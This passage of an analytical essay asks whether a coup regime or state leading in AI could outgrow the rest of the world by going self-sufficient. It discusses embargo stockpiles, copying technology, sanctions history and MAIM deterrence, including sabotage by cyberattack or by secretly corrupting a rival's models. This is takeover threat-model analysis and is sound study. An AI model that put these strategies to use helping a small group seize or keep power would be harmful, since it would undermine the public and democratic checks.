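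Economies that trade with each other count as one large economy. If the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, stopped trading while everyone else continued, the same equation implies that its output would rise from 25 to only 36 after 12 periods, while the rest of the world's would rise from 75 to 750. The US share would fall below 5 percent. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to stop trading without falling behind.

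Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI might come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. China might also pass 50 percent if it led in AI, especially if the most advanced systems required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, but a regime that had seized power in Washington could not assume that those countries would remain allied with it.

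### If the losses are unequal

Davidson accepts that no country makes everything it needs. An America cut off from ASML would have to rediscover ASML's know-how before it could make more advanced chips. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, so the United States keeps its share of the total. If that share was above half, the United States could still outgrow the others.

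In the equation, if both blocs lose the same proportion, their shares don't change but both grow more slowly. The two blocs fall from 60 and 40 to 20 and 13, and the larger one needs 45 periods instead of 15 to reach 86 percent. Davidson argues that a ruler might accept such a delay, because an economy that doubled every year, or eventually every week, would soon recover.

The argument is much weaker if the losses are unequal. Under an embargo, the regime would lose all its foreign suppliers, while other countries would still trade with one another. A country with 60 percent of world output would fall behind the rest of the world combined if it alone lost more than a third of its output. If it lost two thirds, it would need to start with more than 75 percent to stay ahead. Ossa's median loss from autarky, about 36 percent of income, would be just enough to erase a lead of 60 to 40. The highest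 estimate for the United States, 13 percent, would not, but it is for today's economy, which relies far less on advanced chips than an automated one would.

A regime could reduce the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually. Davidson considers it especially plausible that a country would replace one import after another, so that its output never falls and only grows more slowly for a while. This requires foreign suppliers to keep selling to the country for years while it prepares to replace them.

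### Copying the leader

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his own argument is that countries behind the frontier can copy technology that the leader has to discover. Copying is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. If the blocs of 60 and 40 shared every new technology immediately, both would grow at a rate set by their combined output, and their shares would not change.

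Preventing this would be hard. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, a single published graph made it easier for others to build something similar. Buyers can take robots and chips apart. The leader's own companies would also want to sell. American AI firms would have plenty of machine intelligence to offer, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. So an American firm's AI might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, and both companies would profit. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AI.

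A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many of these sales and accept lower income in the meantime. Davidson doubts that a democratic United States would do this, since voters and companies would resist, but thinks a small group that had staged a coup might. Such a group would probably want dominance for its own sake, and with obedient AI running the government and much of the economy, it could block the sales. Coup regimes, which have the weakest claim to foreign cooperation, could therefore have the most reason to give it up.

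Secrecy could also hold back the regime's own economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the countries that gained power in past technological revolutions were those that spread a new technology widely through their economies, whether or not they had pioneered it. A ruler who kept the best AI inside a few loyal ministries and companies would have fewer leaks, but the country's other factories would have to wait to use it. People who expect rapid change reply that advanced AI, unlike electricity and computers, might overcome the obstacles to its own adoption.

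A bloc might also fail to form because its members could foresee being left behind in turn. If countries with 51 percent of world output can outgrow the rest, then members with 26 of those 51 percentage points can later do the same to their partners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

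### A small state with a head start

Some forecasters think a head start could make up for small size. Kokotajlo (2019) made an early version of this case in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In a reply to Davidson's post, he argued that even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it was years, or perhaps only months, ahead in using AI to improve AI, and if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo on it.

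His main reason is that people copy at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as normal, and foreign engineers take a year to work out how one of its products is made, the leader will have made a century's worth of ordinary progress by then. Davidson answered that foreign engineers would have AI too, which would speed up their copying. The leader would also need the knowledge and machines of companies such as ASML, which could wait six months and deal with a rival. Kokotajlo briefly considered Israel with a six-month lead and 5 percent of the world's computing power, but conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would quickly catch up.

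Kokotajlo had already found a flaw in his 2019 argument and explains it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world). If the world produces 100 important ideas a year, a project that has kept 300 to itself is three years ahead. If everyone starts producing ideas ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000. A leader can do that if it makes most of the discoveries itself, but not if nine tenths of its progress comes from ideas that anyone can use.

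The condition about embargoes matters most here, because a small state whose rulers had seized power unlawfully would be among the most likely to face one. Kokotajlo thinks an embargo might fail, depending on how much industry and raw material a country needs to start a robot economy. Binder started with all of American industry, and a small state has only a fraction as much.

### Does AI make trade more valuable?

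Most forecasts for the next ten or fifteen years predict that AI will increase trade. eTrade for all, a partnership led by the United Nations' trade agency, describes a projection that by 2040 AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent and world output by 12 to 13 percent. AI would make shipping and paperwork cheaper, create new services that companies can sell abroad, and raise productivity most in industries that already trade heavily.

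If trade grows that much more than output, its share of the economy rises by about a fifth. The United States would then import 9.6 percent of what it buys instead of 8 percent, and its loss from autarky, by the standard formula with an elasticity of 5, would be 2.0 percent of income instead of 1.7. A country that bought 60 percent of its goods abroad instead of 50 would lose 17 percent instead of 13. On these figures, AI would increase the loss from isolation, but not dramatically.

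Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), most of them at the OECD, studied how trade would spread the gains from AI in *AI meets trade*. They first estimated how much AI would raise productivity in each of 45 industries in 76 countries, based on the tasks AI can speed up and the share of firms likely to use it. They then put those gains into a model of world trade. In their central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person in OECD countries over ten years, with Mexico and Colombia near the bottom of that range and the United States near the top.

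Cheaper imports account for a sizeable part of these gains, up to half in central and eastern Europe and more in parts of Latin America. AI raises productivity most in services such as finance and software, where buyers find it relatively hard to switch between countries' versions. A country that stopped trading would lose access to some of the goods and services that AI had improved most.

To find out whether a country could rely on AI used elsewhere, Filippucci and colleagues ran the model once for each country, assuming that country alone did not adopt AI. Income growth in the median OECD country rose by only 0.03 percentage points a year, which left income about 0.3 percent higher after a decade. Consumers still got cheaper imports, but foreign competitors took so much business from local firms that the two effects nearly cancelled out.

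This is good evidence that trade cannot replace a country's own use of AI. It is much weaker evidence about a country that uses AI intensively and does not trade, because the model does not compare trade with autarky. The model also assumes modest AI, which raises productivity in farming and other manual work by about 1 percent in ten years. The results might be very different if robots could run whole factories.

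Trade may also help firms learn to use AI, because they see how their suppliers use it. A summary by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues reports that, if this effect is strong, Mexico's gains from AI roughly triple because of its close ties with American companies. If the effect is only as strong as past research on patents suggests, the extra gain is modest.

### The price of costlier machines

An embargo could slow automation by making machines more expensive. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) gives a simple way to estimate the delay, although it is about poor countries that adopt AI late. Companies automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. If machine costs halve every three years, a country where machines cost twice as much as elsewhere reaches that point three years later, and one where they cost four times as much reaches it six years later.

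Suppose full automation raises growth from 2 to 18 percent a year. Each year of delay then costs the country 16 percentage points of extra growth, and once everyone has automated, its income is lower by a factor of

e^(0.16 × years of delay)

| Cost of machines under an embargo | Delay | How many times higher income would be without it |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 3 years | 1.6 |
| Four times as much | 6 years | 2.6 |
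| Ten times as much | 10 years | 4.9 |

The 18 percent comes from another theoretical model, and Latham-Proença does not offer it as a forecast. The calculation also leaves out trade, so it covers only the delay. Even so, it implies that delay could harm a closed economy more than the one-off loss that the standard formula measures. That loss might be a few percent of income, while a few years' delay during very fast growth could reduce income by more than half.

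In this model the gap stops widening when the slower country finishes automating, but it keeps widening in Davidson's because the larger economy always grows faster. A regime with less than half of world output would do badly in either model.

### How long would outsiders keep their leverage?

An embargo puts pressure on a regime from the time its stocks run out until it can make a substitute. If AI shortened the building work enough, the regime would have a substitute before its stocks ran out, and the embargo would achieve little. The table gives a rough comparison for five inputs, based on the stocks that buyers have typically held. The last column divides the building time by how long the stock lasts.

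| Input | How long the stock lasts | How long a substitute takes | How much faster AI would have to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | 2 months | 3 years | 18 times |
| Oil | 3 months | 5 years | 20 times |
| Helium | 7 months, with recycling | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 9 times |
| AI chips | 6 to 7 years until half have failed | 10 years | 1.5 times |
| Solar panels | At least 20 years | Perhaps 5 to 10 years | Not at all |

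The figures for magnets come from the shortage of 2025 and American plans for a new plant. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold 90 days' worth of net imports. The five years is about how long South Africa took in the 1970s to get from deciding to build its second coal-to-fuel plant to producing the first fuel there. The helium figure is the estimated time to repair Qatar's damaged gas plants, but a country without suitable gas fields could not build a substitute. The ten years for chips is an assumption about a large industrial state, and a small one might take twice as long. None of these estimates allows for secret preparations.

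The chips' long life is the most surprising entry. Advanced chips are the hardest of the five to make, but a regime that owns plenty of them has years to learn to make more. Magnets are far simpler to make, but stocks of them would run out almost at once.

Stocks last longer if production starts before the new industry is complete. If output of a substitute rises steadily from nothing to the full amount over three years, the country needs only a year and a half's supply in stock. A government could also ration what it has. If it kept its magnets for robots and stopped making cars, two months' supply could last a year or more.

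Preparation would make the biggest difference, since most of the short times in the table come from companies that expected no interruption. Gallium is so cheap that the United States could afford ten years' supply. A president who means to stay in office unlawfully can order three years' worth of magnets beforehand and present the purchase as an ordinary precaution, but officers who plan a coup in secret cannot.

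Losing different imports would also hurt at different times. Losing oil would hurt most in the first year, before the country had built new plants or electrified its lorries. Losing chips would hardly matter at first but would become more serious every year. To put pressure on the regime through the chip shortage, outsiders would have to maintain the embargo for five or ten years. The West African states gave up their embargo on Niger after seven months.

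### How the threat of sanctions encourages self-sufficiency

A regime that expects an embargo is more likely to prepare for one. The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that this happened between the world wars. Britain and France had blockaded Germany during the First World War, and the League of Nations, founded in 1920, was supposed to deter aggressors by threatening them with a blockade too. In Mulder's account, the threat helped push Germany, Italy and Japan towards autarky and towards conquering territory that had the raw materials they lacked.

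In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, and about fifty countries restricted trade with Italy. The sanctions did not cover oil, and Italy completed the conquest in May 1936. Mussolini had by then announced a programme of national self-sufficiency. Germany's leaders had seen the sanctions hurt a country with few raw materials, and in 1936 Hitler ordered a four-year plan to produce more fuel and rubber at home.

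Japan depended on the United States for most of its oil and had made little progress with synthetic fuel. When the American government froze Japanese assets in July 1941 and oil shipments stopped, Japan had enough for about two years at most. Its leaders could give up their conquests in China, wait until the fuel ran out, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. They chose the last, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December to keep the American navy from interfering. A regime whose stocks will run out before a substitute is ready can therefore go to war as well as make concessions.

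Hitler wanted conquest and self-sufficiency long before the League of Nations sanctioned Italy, and Germany was short of foreign currency in 1936 anyway. The threat of sanctions probably sped up plans that already existed. China had also set targets for making its own chips years before the American export controls of 2022, but in the three years after those controls, the share of equipment that Chinese chip plants bought from domestic suppliers more than tripled.

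This leaves outsiders with a dilemma, because a threat to cut off supplies works only if the regime believes it, and a regime that believes it will start stockpiling and building substitutes. The problem is worst for inputs that are cheap to store, such as gallium. It is mildest for EUV lithography machines, which take so long to develop that a regime would still face a long wait even if it started work as soon as it heard the threat.

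### Force

A self-sufficient country could still lose its factories to bombs, and self-sufficiency may even increase this danger. A regime that buys its chips from Taiwan depends on plants that its enemies also need and would not want to destroy. If it builds its own plants, those enemies can attack them without losing their own supply of chips. A naval blockade would do little to a country that needed no imports, but few countries are likely to reach that point. A blockade would stop the smuggling that most sanctioned states rely on, and could also cut off islands and coastal cities from the rest of the country.

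*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would use force against any state that seemed about to achieve dominance through AI. A state would fear for its survival if a rival had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, so it would try to disable the rival's project first. If every government expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

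Attackers would have several options short of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating steps, from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Disconnecting a site from the internet would not fully protect it. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no direct internet connection.

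In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, doubts that MAIM would work between great powers. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. There is also no obvious moment to attack, since AI is likely to improve through many small steps and faster in some fields than in others. Two governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough could easily start a war by mistake. Mazarr would rather they promised not to attack, and hid, hardened and dispersed their own systems.

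AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that rivals may not see each other's progress clearly enough for the threat to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if better defences made AI projects very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Supporters have answered some of these objections. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake, so governments would not need to agree on a new doctrine first. It also regards threats of sabotage as self-defence rather than coercion.

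Mazarr's point about numbers is persuasive for data centres in a large country, but less so for chip plants. A regime could spread a thousand chips over dozens of ordinary buildings, while an advanced chip plant is enormous, costs billions of dollars and needs very stable ground and power. He also assumes that the opponent has nuclear weapons. A small state with two or three data centres could do little to deter an attack, which might take only a few aircraft.

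A regime's ambitions would affect the danger too. Rivals would have little reason to risk war over a ruler who used a two-year-old model to read the population's messages, but a strong reason if the country seemed likely to outgrow them. With blocs of 60 and 40, as in the table above, Davidson's equation gives the larger bloc a share of only 69 percent after the first ten periods, then 86 percent after the next five. Rivals who waited for clear evidence might wait too long, so the fear of being outgrown could tempt them to attack while they were still unsure.

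In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the idea that twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. They also consider whether authoritarian governments might lose the race to AGI but still win the race to build industry, where they may have structural advantages.

### Being able to refuse

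A regime that could live without trade would usually still have good reason to trade, since imports would be cheaper than making everything at home. The benefit of self-sufficiency would be a stronger position in negotiations. Davidson expects a country that could outgrow the rest of the world on its own to demand trade terms that preserved its lead.

A standard bargaining model, devised by the mathematician John Nash, shows how this works. Suppose a regime and its trading partners together produce 200 when they trade. Without trade, the regime would produce 60 and the partners 90, so trade adds 50. If the two sides split that gain equally, the regime ends up with 85 and the partners with 115. Now suppose automated factories raise what the regime could produce alone to 90. Trade then adds only 20, and an equal split gives each side 100. The regime is 15 better off, although trade continues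 as before.

In this example the regime could spend up to 15 a year on reserve factories and stockpiles and be no worse off. Outsiders might find the preparations hard to notice, because imports would not fall. The preparations would also weaken foreign pressure before anyone imposed an embargo, since the partners could threaten the regime with a loss of only 10 instead of 25.

The ability to stop trading gives a regime an advantage only if the other side believes it could hold out. China's magnet controls of 2025 were convincing because foreign car plants stopped within weeks while Chinese ones kept running, and China obtained a truce in its trade dispute with the United States without ending the trade. A regime with two years of spare parts could make a similar threat, but its partners would know roughly when the parts would run out.

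For years, South Africa's apartheid government both made fuel from its own coal and paid a premium to buy oil in secret.
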